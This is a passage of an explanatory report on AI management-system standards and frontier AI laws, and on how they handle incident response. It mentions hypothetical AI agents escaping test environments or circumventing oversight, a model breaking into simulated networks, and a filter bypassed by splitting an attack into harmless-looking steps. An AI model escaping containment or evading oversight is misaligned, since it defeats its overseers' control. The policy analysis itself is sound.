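# Management-system standards and incident response requirements for frontier AI developers

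## What standards are and how they come to bind AI developers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a technical standard as a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated activities or their results. The drafters must reach consensus on the text, and a recognised body must approve it. *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a slide deck from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses this definition to separate standards from NIST's own voluntary guidelines. Some standards are very simple, such as the one that fixes the proportions of A4 paper. Others, as AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* explains, describe how a factory should work so that the food it makes is safe to eat.

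A management-system standard, as in the factory example, sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks, what it records and how it corrects failures. Companies that train the most capable AI models now face requirements of this kind from standards bodies and from lawmakers in California and the European Union. Many of these requirements cover how a company responds to incidents, in which a model, or an AI agent that acts through software tools, causes harm or nearly does.

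People in AI policy also use the word "standard" more loosely. Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* uses it for any detailed and mutually agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough", whether or not a standards body has issued it. Conversely, he notes that some formal technical standards are behind a paywall and few people read them.

### Five types of standard

In a 2024 article for UNESCO, Christopher Thomas and Florian Ostmann sorted standards into five types by purpose. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) applies their taxonomy to frontier AI. The examples below all come from the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and some are still in draft.

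| Type | What it fixes | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational and terminology | Shared words and definitions | ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terminology |
| Process and management | How an organisation works | ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems |
| Measurement | Metrics and reference points | ISO/IEC 4213, on performance metrics for classification and similar tasks |
| Product testing and performance | Test methods and required results | The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) |
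| Interface and networking | How products exchange data and work together | ISO/IEC 25870, a data schema for AI incident reports |

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* combines measurement with product testing because the two overlap so much for frontier AI, and ISO/IEC 4213 could go in either row.

Process standards differ more sharply from the rest. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model can break into a company's network without human help. A terminology standard can define "without human help", a measurement standard can specify how to score an attempt, and a testing standard can specify how to run the trial and perhaps what score is too high. A process standard leaves all of that open, but it can require that somebody test the model before release, that the developer keep the result, and that a named manager have the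 authority to stop the release. A developer can follow every step, misjudge whether the model is dangerous, and still conform. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* likewise distinguishes audits under that standard, which assess the management system, from the EU AI Act, which targets individual AI systems.

Standards bodies can write a process standard before scientists agree on a test, and the standard can cover models that nobody has built yet. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunication agency, the ITU, describes high-level management and process standards as "trailing-edge" work for well-established problems, in contrast to attempts to codify every frontier risk.

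### Who writes them

The main international forum is the ISO and IEC committee mentioned above, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Each country sends a delegation from one national body and has an equal vote. Work begins when members approve a proposal, so the committee does not set its own agenda. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 brief, counted 39 participating members, 31 published standards and 35 more under development in August 2024, and ITU gave 48 participating members in 2025. The brief also notes that the delegates mostly come from general standards organisations, lack deep expertise in AI and turn to stakeholders at home for it, which gives industry an opening to capture the process. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked the public about AI accountability, and the caveats its *role of standards* draws from the comments include the immaturity of AI standards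 and the dominance of industry over other participants.

CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) for AI in June 2021. It now drafts standards in support of the EU AI Act and adopts ISO/IEC documents where they fit. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) counted 25 activities under way and 15 published standards, including adopted ISO/IEC documents. JTC 21 is separate from SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee for AI, although the AIQI Consortium's FAQ treats "JTC 21" as an informal name for SC 42. Only JTC 21 writes standards at the request of the European Commission.

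The United States lets the private sector lead on standards, and NIST describes the federal government as one participant among many. NIST does research before standardisation starts, sends experts to SC 42 and publishes its own guidance. Its AI centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" here means ordinary AI. A recent executive order directs agencies to use the term in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's tasks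 include developing security guidelines, helping industry with voluntary standards, and evaluating models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

The centre is small for that list of duties. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of November 2026, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics cited in the story worry about the centre's independence, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it money and prominence.

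China's main body for AI security standards is TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity, which works under the state's Standardization Administration. China also takes part in the international bodies, so Chinese and American experts may well work on the same SC 42 text.

### Why the pace is a problem

ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, though a committee may reopen a text whenever it chooses. Guidance from a single agency can take longer to update. NIST published its handbook on computer security incidents, SP 800-61, in 2004 and revised it in 2012 and 2025, according to Nelson (2026), *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. Large language models were invented and spread into offices and homes during the thirteen years between those revisions.

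European drafting has also run late. The Commission revised its deadline for the AI Act standards, and *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) expected the work to continue into 2026, which left companies unsure which requirements they would have to meet. The draft standard on quality management for the Act, prEN 18286, reached public enquiry only in October 2025, according to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026).

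AI capabilities change every few months. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, concludes that standards bodies can either revise specific requirements as fast as the technology changes or keep to phrases such as "state of the art" and "best practices", which give users and auditors little guidance. Process standards naturally tend to be abstract. For example, a rule that someone must have the power to halt a training run will make sense for any future model, but it gives an auditor no way to judge whether that person would halt the right run.

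NIST has tried to shorten the time it takes to develop a standard with its Zero Drafts. It picks a topic, publishes an outline, gathers comments, and writes a full draft before handing the text to a formal standards body. In March 2026, NIST still said the time savings remained to be seen. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) warns that if such efforts fail, corporate platforms will set de facto standards and everyone else will adapt to them. This has already partly happened in frontier AI, where the leading developers wrote their own frontier safety frameworks before any formal standard on the subject existed. These documents name the dangerous capabilities the developers test for and what they do at each threshold.

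Incident response may be a better candidate for standardisation than most topics. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* reports that NIST's 2024 plan for engagement on AI standards listed "incident response and recovery plans" among the subjects that were both urgent and ready to standardise. The plan listed interpretability, the study of why a model produces a given output, among those that needed more scientific work first.

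### From voluntary to binding

Publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it. An obligation can arise in four ways, some much more binding than others.

The most direct way to make a standard binding is for a legislature or regulator to cite it, or a class of standards, in a legal text. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) recommends this practice because it spares governments from writing their own technical requirements, which can differ from country to country and raise costs for business. The legal effect depends on the wording. If a law orders companies to comply with a named standard, each "shall" in that standard becomes a legal duty, while its guidance remains non-binding. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, has a weaker requirement that large developers describe how they incorporate national and international standards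 into their safety frameworks.

EU law has a more elaborate mechanism, the harmonised standard, which works in steps:

1. The European Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request. They accepted the one for the AI Act in May 2023.
2. JTC 21 writes a draft, and the national standards bodies comment and vote on it.
3. The Commission assesses the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal of the European Union.
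4. From then on a company that follows the standard enjoys a presumption of conformity. Authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers, unless evidence shows otherwise.

The standard remains voluntary even then. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its approach satisfies the law, which most companies would rather not do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) stresses that international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 create no presumption of conformity without publication in the Official Journal. A developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may be well organised, but it gains no such protection under the Act. The standards that JTC 21 is drafting mainly support the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For now, a Code of Practice takes their place for the largest general-purpose models.

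A contract can bind a developer without legislation. A bank that buys access to a model might require its supplier to hold a certificate, or to give notice of any incident within a day. If the supplier breached these terms, the bank could claim damages or end the contract. Brundage lists government and company procurement, investors' checks before large loans and insurers' criteria among the pressures that could work this way. Buyers seem to want more such terms. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop in May 2026 with over 400 participants found a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' duties. The weakness of this route is that people harmed by an AI agent usually cannot enforce a contract they are not party to.

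That stranger can sue for negligence, and the court may treat a published standard as evidence of the precautions a careful company would have taken. In US law, following or ignoring a standard rarely settles the question. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio to receive weather warnings. Few owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can lag behind what care requires. A frontier developer could therefore follow every current standard and still lose. It could also lose partly because it ignored voluntary guidance, so NIST's guidelines carry more legal weight than their voluntary status suggests.

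### Which companies count as frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers need a measurable threshold, and most have chosen the amount of computation used in training. SB 53 applies to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

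The EU AI Act's nearest equivalent to a "frontier developer" is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A company whose largest model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations would thus face the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but none under SB 53. Computation is a rough measure of capability, because a better training method can produce an equally capable model with less of it. The Act therefore lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate a model below it as posing such risk.

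### The stages of an incident

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents that arise while developers train or evaluate AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives their five headings as prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The older cycle in SP 800-61 had four phases and ended with "post-incident activity", the stage at which an organisation learns from what happened. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services, in an abstract for a workshop at NIST (2026), called that cycle proven but thought that every phase needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an autonomous agent. Between them, the two schemes cover six stages:

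- Prepare: before anything goes wrong, the developer assigns roles, sets up monitoring and builds the means to stop a model or an agent.
- Detect: staff or automated monitors notice an event and judge whether it is an incident, a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not) or neither.
- Contain: the developer keeps the harm from spreading, for instance by cutting an agent's network access or revoking its passwords.
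- Report: the developer notifies the authorities that the law names and, where necessary, the people affected.
- Recover: the developer restores safe operation and decides on what conditions to restart whatever it stopped.
- Learn: the developer works out why the event happened and changes its systems and procedures accordingly.

The stages overlap in practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguished reporting from the other stages in slides for the May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Response happens in real time and involves the developer's own teams and the affected parties, while a report usually goes one way, from company to authority, within a fixed period. A developer may therefore have to report an incident to a regulator before its engineers have contained it.

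## What a management-system standard requires of a developer

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 as the first international standard for an AI management system. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. Dhiman (2026) explains in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

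Clauses 1 to 3 contain the scope, references and definitions, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. The word "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Much of what a frontier developer would want to know about incidents is in the "should" and "can" statements.

### Clauses 4 to 10

| Clause | What goes in | What the company must do | What record comes out |
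|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Laws, contracts, the purpose of its AI systems, the expectations of people they affect | Decide which of these matter and draw the boundary of the management system | A written scope |
| 5. Leadership | The scope and the company's strategy | Have top management set an AI policy, provide resources and assign responsibilities | The AI policy |
| 6. Planning | The context and the policy | Set risk criteria and objectives, and design processes to assess risks, treat them and assess impacts | The objectives, the risk processes, a list of controls with reasons, a treatment plan |
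| 7. Support | The resources and skills that the plans call for | Supply them, make staff aware of the policy, plan communication, control documents | Evidence of competence, up-to-date documents |
| 8. Operation | The plans, and any significant change | Carry out the assessments, apply the controls and verify that they work | The results of each assessment and treatment |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitoring data, earlier audits and reviews | Measure performance, audit the system internally, have top management review it | Measurements, audit results, the decisions of the review |
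| 10. Improvement | Failures to meet a requirement | Correct them, remove their causes and check the remedy | The nature of each failure, the action taken and its result |

Clause 4 lets a company largely decide what its management system covers. The company must take account of the laws and expectations it has identified, but no clause lists activities that the system must cover. If the system covers only part of a company, "top management" means the people who run that part. A frontier developer could therefore build its system around the models it sells and leave out the research group that trains them.

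Most of the substantive requirements are in clause 6. The risk assessment must cover consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the company. The impact assessment must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, which matters for a model that can help a criminal as readily as a security engineer.

The clauses form a plan-do-check-act cycle. Dhiman points out that ISO/IEC 42001 shares this cycle with the standards for information security and quality. Roughly, a company plans under clauses 4 to 6, does the work under 7 and 8, checks it under 9 and acts on the findings under 10. Under clause 8, staff apply the controls set out in the treatment plan from clause 6. Under clause 9, auditors and top management receive data on how those controls perform. Top management then decides on changes, which the company must carry out in a planned way. This may require new objectives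 or a new risk assessment.

If a treatment does not work, clause 8 requires the company to review it and update the plan, whether or not a management review is due.

The company decides how long a full cycle takes. The standard requires audits and management reviews at "planned intervals", so a yearly cycle would conform. A frontier developer might release several models in a year. The standard partly makes up for this by requiring the company to reassess risks after a significant change, though the company judges which changes are significant.

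### The 38 controls and how to leave one out

A control is a measure that changes a risk or keeps it at its current level. Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups.

| Group | Number | What the controls call for |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | An AI policy that fits the company's other policies, with regular reviews |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Clear roles, and a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Records of the data, tools, computing power and staff behind each system |
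| Impact assessment | 4 | A process for assessing effects on individuals and society, with documented results |
| Life cycle | 9 | Objectives, specifications, tests, a deployment plan, monitoring, technical documents and event logs |
| Data | 5 | Rules on how the company acquires, checks, traces and prepares data |
| Information for outsiders | 4 | User information, a channel for reports of harm, a plan for communicating incidents, a list of reporting duties |
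| Use | 3 | Processes and objectives for responsible use, within the intended purpose |
| Third parties | 3 | A division of responsibilities with partners, checks on suppliers, attention to customers' needs |

A company is supposed to start from its own risks, decide which controls it needs to treat them, and then check those controls against Annex A for anything it missed. It then writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding each control. A company may exclude a control because, for example, the risk assessment showed no need for it or no outside rule requires it. It may also exclude a whole group of controls, for one system or for all of them.

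For example, a developer that runs a model only in-house could exclude the control that calls for a plan to communicate incidents to users, on the ground that the model has no outside users. An auditor might find this unconvincing, since the developer's own staff are users too. The standard does not make that control compulsory, so the auditor would have to judge whether the reason for excluding it is good enough. Only controls can be excluded, so a company that skips the internal audit or the management review does not conform.

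Annex B gives guidance on each control. A company can depart from this guidance without explaining why in its statement of applicability.

### What the standard asks for when something goes wrong

The control on reporting concerns requires the company to have a process that an engineer could use to report, for example, that an AI agent has tried to leave its test environment. According to the guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, qualified staff with powers to investigate should run this process, and people who use it should be protected from reprisals. They should be able to escalate a concern to management "in a timely manner" and get a response within "an appropriate time frame". Another control requires a channel for users and other outsiders to report harm.

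The control on communicating incidents requires a documented plan for telling users about them. According to its guidance, laws and contracts can specify which incidents a company must communicate, how quickly, to which authorities and in what detail. The standard itself specifies none of these, so a plan to inform users within a month could satisfy the control where no law or contract sets a shorter deadline.

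Clause 10 comes closest to the containment and learning stages of incident response. When a "nonconformity" (a failure to fulfil a requirement) occurs, the developer must control and correct it, deal with the consequences, find the causes, look for similar cases and check that its remedy worked. However, an incident need not involve a nonconformity. If an agent escapes even though staff followed every procedure, the developer might argue that nobody breached a requirement. An auditor could answer that the standard's definition of a requirement includes unstated but customary expectations. A developer can avoid this argument by stating in writing that agents must stay inside their test environments.

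The standard contains very little about containment. Its guidance on technical documents suggests a plan for managing failures, which "can" include returning to an earlier version or turning off features. No clause or control requires the means to halt a training run or cut an agent's network access, and none sets conditions for restarting what the company has stopped. The control on event logs requires logging at least while a system is in use and lets the company decide whether to log during other phases. That is a serious gap for frontier developers, because the incidents that NIST and two other agencies addressed in their ten practices of October 2026 arise during training and evaluation. The guidance refers readers to ISO/IEC 27001 for more on managing security incidents, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 27035, is devoted to that subject.

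### Companion standards

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk process but does not explain in detail how to run one. ISO 31000 gives general guidance for any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894 adapts it to AI. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe five core stages of risk management:

1. Planning sets the scope, the objectives and the criteria for acceptable risk.
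2. Identification finds the sources of risk and the events they could cause.
3. Analysis estimates how likely and how severe the consequences are.
4. Evaluation compares those estimates with the criteria.
5. Mitigation reduces the risk until it is acceptable.

Ziosi and colleagues point out that standards define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. If thieves copied a frontier model, the first definition would draw attention to the developer's lost revenue, and the second to the people the thieves might hurt with it. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51 because protecting human life is the main objective in settings such as frontier AI. ISO/IEC 42001 follows the broader definition in ISO 31000, but a note to clause 6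 allows a company to use the one in Guide 51.

ISO/IEC 42005 covers the impact assessment. Its draft has sections on allocating responsibilities, recording and reporting, approval, and monitoring and review, according to a NIST table that compares the draft with NIST's own risk framework.

ISO/IEC 27001 sets out a management system for information security. A frontier developer needs one to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The standard has the same clause structure as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems, so a company can run both systems together with one set of audits and reviews. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (Pötsch, 2024) examines how well Germany's national security catalogue, which is compatible with ISO/IEC 27001, covers AI. Pötsch found that many existing parts of the catalogue still applied,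 but proposed four new ones, on governance, data, models and platforms. The paper also found that the ISO standards do not clearly define the boundary between the two management systems.

Information security means keeping information confidential, intact and available. A management system for information security is therefore well suited to dealing with the theft of a model, but less suited to dealing with a model that breaks into someone else's network.

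### The European standard for quality management

The EU has its own management-system standard, EN 18286, which supports Article 17 of the AI Act. That article requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that the standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission's decision on it appeared in the Official Journal. A provider that follows EN 18286 can now claim the presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers.

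The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties themselves. Dhiman gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

EN 18286 changes less for frontier developers than the announcement suggests. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies the main audience as organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service. A developer that sells a recruitment tool built on its own model has good reason to follow the standard, but the Code of Practice remains the guide for the underlying general-purpose model.

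ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard, as the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), shows. Adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, and Pötsch noted in 2024 that the standard did not cover everything the Act requires.

### A worked example: a model that is better at cyberattack

Suppose a developer that fully complies with ISO/IEC 42001 tests a new model on 20 simulated company networks six weeks before release. The previous model broke into 2 of them without human help, and the new one breaks into 12.

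The developer knows this only because it chose to run the test. The control on verification and validation requires it to define how it will test a system, but does not specify cyberattack or any other capability to test for. If the developer had not run the test, it would have had no result to assess.

**Risk assessment.** Clause 8 requires a new assessment when a significant change occurs. The developer has to decide whether the jump from 2 to 12 counts. If it does, staff estimate the consequences for the company, individuals and society, and how likely they are. They might conclude that criminals would probably use the model against small firms with weak security, and that an attack on a power grid is unlikely but possible.

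They then compare these findings with the company's risk criteria. Clause 6 requires criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks, but leaves the company to decide where the line should be. One developer might decide that a model is too dangerous for general release if it breaks into half of the test networks, while another might set the limit at 18 out of 20. In its comparison of the standard's final draft with its own framework, NIST matches this part of clause 6 to a passage about "the organization's risk tolerance". Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* ISO/IEC 42001 lists "How do we judge acceptable error?" among the questions that the standard helps teams to answer consistently, though a team could consistently accept reckless risks.

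If the risk is above the company's limit, the developer could treat it by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what users ask, offering the model only to vetted security firms, or postponing the release. It must select "appropriate" treatment options and check its controls against Annex A. The check will not help much, since none of the 38 controls in Annex A mentions refusals or filters. The developer has to design its own controls and decide how well they must work. In this example, it chooses a filter and a general release.

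**Approval.** Managers designated by the company must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the filter in place. Clause 9 requires internal auditors to be impartial, but there is no such requirement for the person who accepts the risk, so the executive in charge of the launch could do it. If the developer has adopted the control on deployment, it must also meet its release requirements before deploying, though it writes these requirements itself and can revise them.

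**Monitoring.** After the release, the developer must check whether the filter works, using methods and a timetable it chooses. If a researcher reports two months later that the filter fails when a user splits an attack into harmless-looking steps, clause 8 requires the developer to review this risk treatment and update its plan. If the failure also breaches a requirement, clause 10 requires the developer to find the cause and look for similar weaknesses. The developer may keep the model on sale while it does so, and no clause sets a deadline for the repair.

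**Management review.** At the next planned review, top management must consider the monitoring results, audit findings, corrective actions and relevant changes outside the company. It may tighten the risk criteria, or it may loosen them because a competitor has released a model that breaks into 15 networks. The notes to clause 4 list the "competitive landscape" among the external issues a company can take into account, and a planned, documented change of this kind would conform to the text of the standard.

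So two developers with the same test result could both conform, even if one released its model and the other shelved it. But each would have written down its criteria, its assessment and its managers' approval. After a real attack, an investigator with access to these records could establish whether the company had foreseen the danger and who had decided to go ahead. However, the standard lets interested parties see the list of controls only "as appropriate", and gives them no right to see the risk assessment.

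### The objection that these standards are for narrow AI

Ziosi and colleagues argue that existing standards on AI risk, including ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task, such as reading X-rays. The committees that wrote these standards did most of their work before general-purpose models emerged.

The guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition discusses error rates for tasks such as classification and ranking, and gives poor image resolution as a reason why a system might miss its target. The security threats it names are all attacks on the model: data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data), model stealing, and model inversion (working out the training data from a model's behaviour). The list is open-ended, but it does not include a model attacking somebody else's computers.

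A more basic difficulty is that companies must determine risks according to a system's domain, context and intended use. A company that makes software for reading X-rays can describe all of these. A frontier model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, and its developer will not know most of its eventual uses. The duty to consider foreseeable misuse helps in principle, but Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Dhiman also sees a widening gap between ISO/IEC 42001 and general-purpose and agentic AI, and finds the same gap in NIST's framework and the AI Act.

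The standard is arguably general enough to accommodate frontier AI. The list of controls in Annex A is explicitly not exhaustive, and clause 6 requires companies to identify any further controls they need. A developer could use the capability thresholds from its frontier safety framework as risk criteria, make a set of dangerous-capability tests a condition of release, and add a control that gives a named person the power to halt a training run. None of this would require a new edition of the standard, and the internal audit would then check whether staff had followed the new rules.

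Adding such criteria works only where somebody knows what they should be. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish between problems caused by a lack of scientific consensus and problems caused by companies failing to apply an existing one. An audit can uncover a failure to apply agreed practice, but it cannot settle how many simulated break-ins make a model too dangerous to release. Clause 6 also requires that repeated risk assessments can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", which will be hard if a new prompt or tool changes what the model can do.

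The reply also shows only that a developer can add frontier-specific criteria. A developer that sets no limit on cyberattack capability may still conform to the standard, unless a law or contract requires it to set one.

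## What rules for frontier developers add to a general management system

Rules written for frontier developers make it harder for them to leave out a limit on dangerous capabilities. The main ones are the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), California's SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. All three rely on the developer's own frontier safety framework.

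CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. It found that all nine included duties to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. The most demanding American bills failed, while more modest ones that match industry practice became law. For example, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

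### The duties in each text

The EU Code goes furthest. It is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a provider may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. Signing it does not settle the matter either, since adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that signs agrees to take these steps before it puts a model on the market:

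1. It identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others.
2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working through scenarios, and estimating the probability and severity of harm.
3. It compares the results with the acceptance criteria in its framework. It must leave a safety margin, partly because tests may fail to bring out everything a model can do.
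4. If a risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again. It may not go on developing, selling or using the model until the risk is acceptable, and it must withdraw or recall a model if necessary.

The developer then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see how the model behaved. For its most capable models, the developer must normally update the report every six months.

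SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe what they do. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to write and publish a framework that covers ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, responses to critical safety incidents and risks from internal use. The law does not specify how low a threshold must be or how well a safeguard must work. But the developer must follow the framework it publishes, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does.

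SB 53 also requires a transparency report with each new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that companies usually publish with a model. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details but must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

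Developers do not need a transparency report for a model used only inside the company. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. The state receives these summaries through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

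The New York governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Amendments brought it much closer to California's SB 53, and many passages of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now match that law almost word for word, but the two laws differ in places. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. Developers need the state's agreement to submit internal-use summaries on any schedule other than quarterly. A large developer must also file a statement of its owners and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The Act doesn't cover companies that only use or build on other companies' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and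 Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | As in SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
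| Named risks | The four compulsory risks, plus any others the developer identifies | Weapons assistance, unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, and evasion of control, if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage | As in SB 53, but a fall in share value does not count as damage |
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached | The developer describes its own | The developer describes its own in detail |
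| Safeguards | Strong enough to make the risk acceptable, with an outline in advance for each tier | The developer describes its own | The developer describes its own in detail |
| Security of model weights | A stated goal that specifies which attackers the developer must withstand, and listed measures or equivalents | The developer describes how it protects unreleased weights | As in SB 53, in detail |
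| Assigned responsibility | Oversight, management, monitoring and assurance, each with a responsible person or body | The developer describes its internal governance | As in SB 53, in detail, plus three named contacts for the state |
| Updates | An assessment every 12 months, or sooner after warning signs, and a log of changes | A yearly review, with material changes and reasons published within 30 days | As in SB 53 |
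| Models used only in-house | Some duties during development, but the full assessment is tied mainly to market release | Covered by the framework and the periodic summaries | As in SB 53, but the state must agree to a different schedule |

### What these rules contain that a general standard lacks

ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company determine which risks matter. The three newer texts list some that a developer must consider, including cyberattack. The American definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack on a hospital network could qualify if a criminal left the model to run unsupervised, but probably not if he approved each step. The damage must also come from a single incident, so a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would not qualify, even though they total $2 billion.

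Capability thresholds supply the limit missing from the previous section's example, where a new model broke into 12 of 20 test networks and the company could decide afterwards whether 12 was too many. Under the EU Code, a developer must define its capability tiers beforehand, justify them and include at least one that the model has not reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far, which makes it consider the next danger while it still has time to prepare.

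The Code also requires tests at set trigger points. For example, a developer might run automated cyberattack tests each time it doubles the computing power used in a training run, then test more thoroughly if the scores jump. The developer chooses the trigger points, but it still has less discretion over when to reassess a model than it would under ISO/IEC 42001.

Choosing safeguards in advance also helps a company resist commercial pressure. Shortly before a launch, with customers waiting and a competitor about to release its own model, a company has strong reasons to decide that a cheap filter is good enough. The Code therefore requires the framework to outline which safeguards each tier would need. The outline need only be "high-level", so it may not specify how well the filter has to work.

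The Code also improves how responsibility for risk is divided. In the earlier example, the executive in charge of the launch could also accept the remaining risk. The Code describes an arrangement that regulators will presume sufficient, in which the people who run the risky business still manage its risks day to day, but a senior executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors how they do it.

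SB 53's coverage of models used internally may matter most for incidents during training and evaluation. A company can limit its ISO/IEC 42001 system to the products it sells, but SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. In practice, this protection depends on the developer's own assessments. The state receives a summary of them, so a brief, careless assessment would give it little information.

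### One document for several laws

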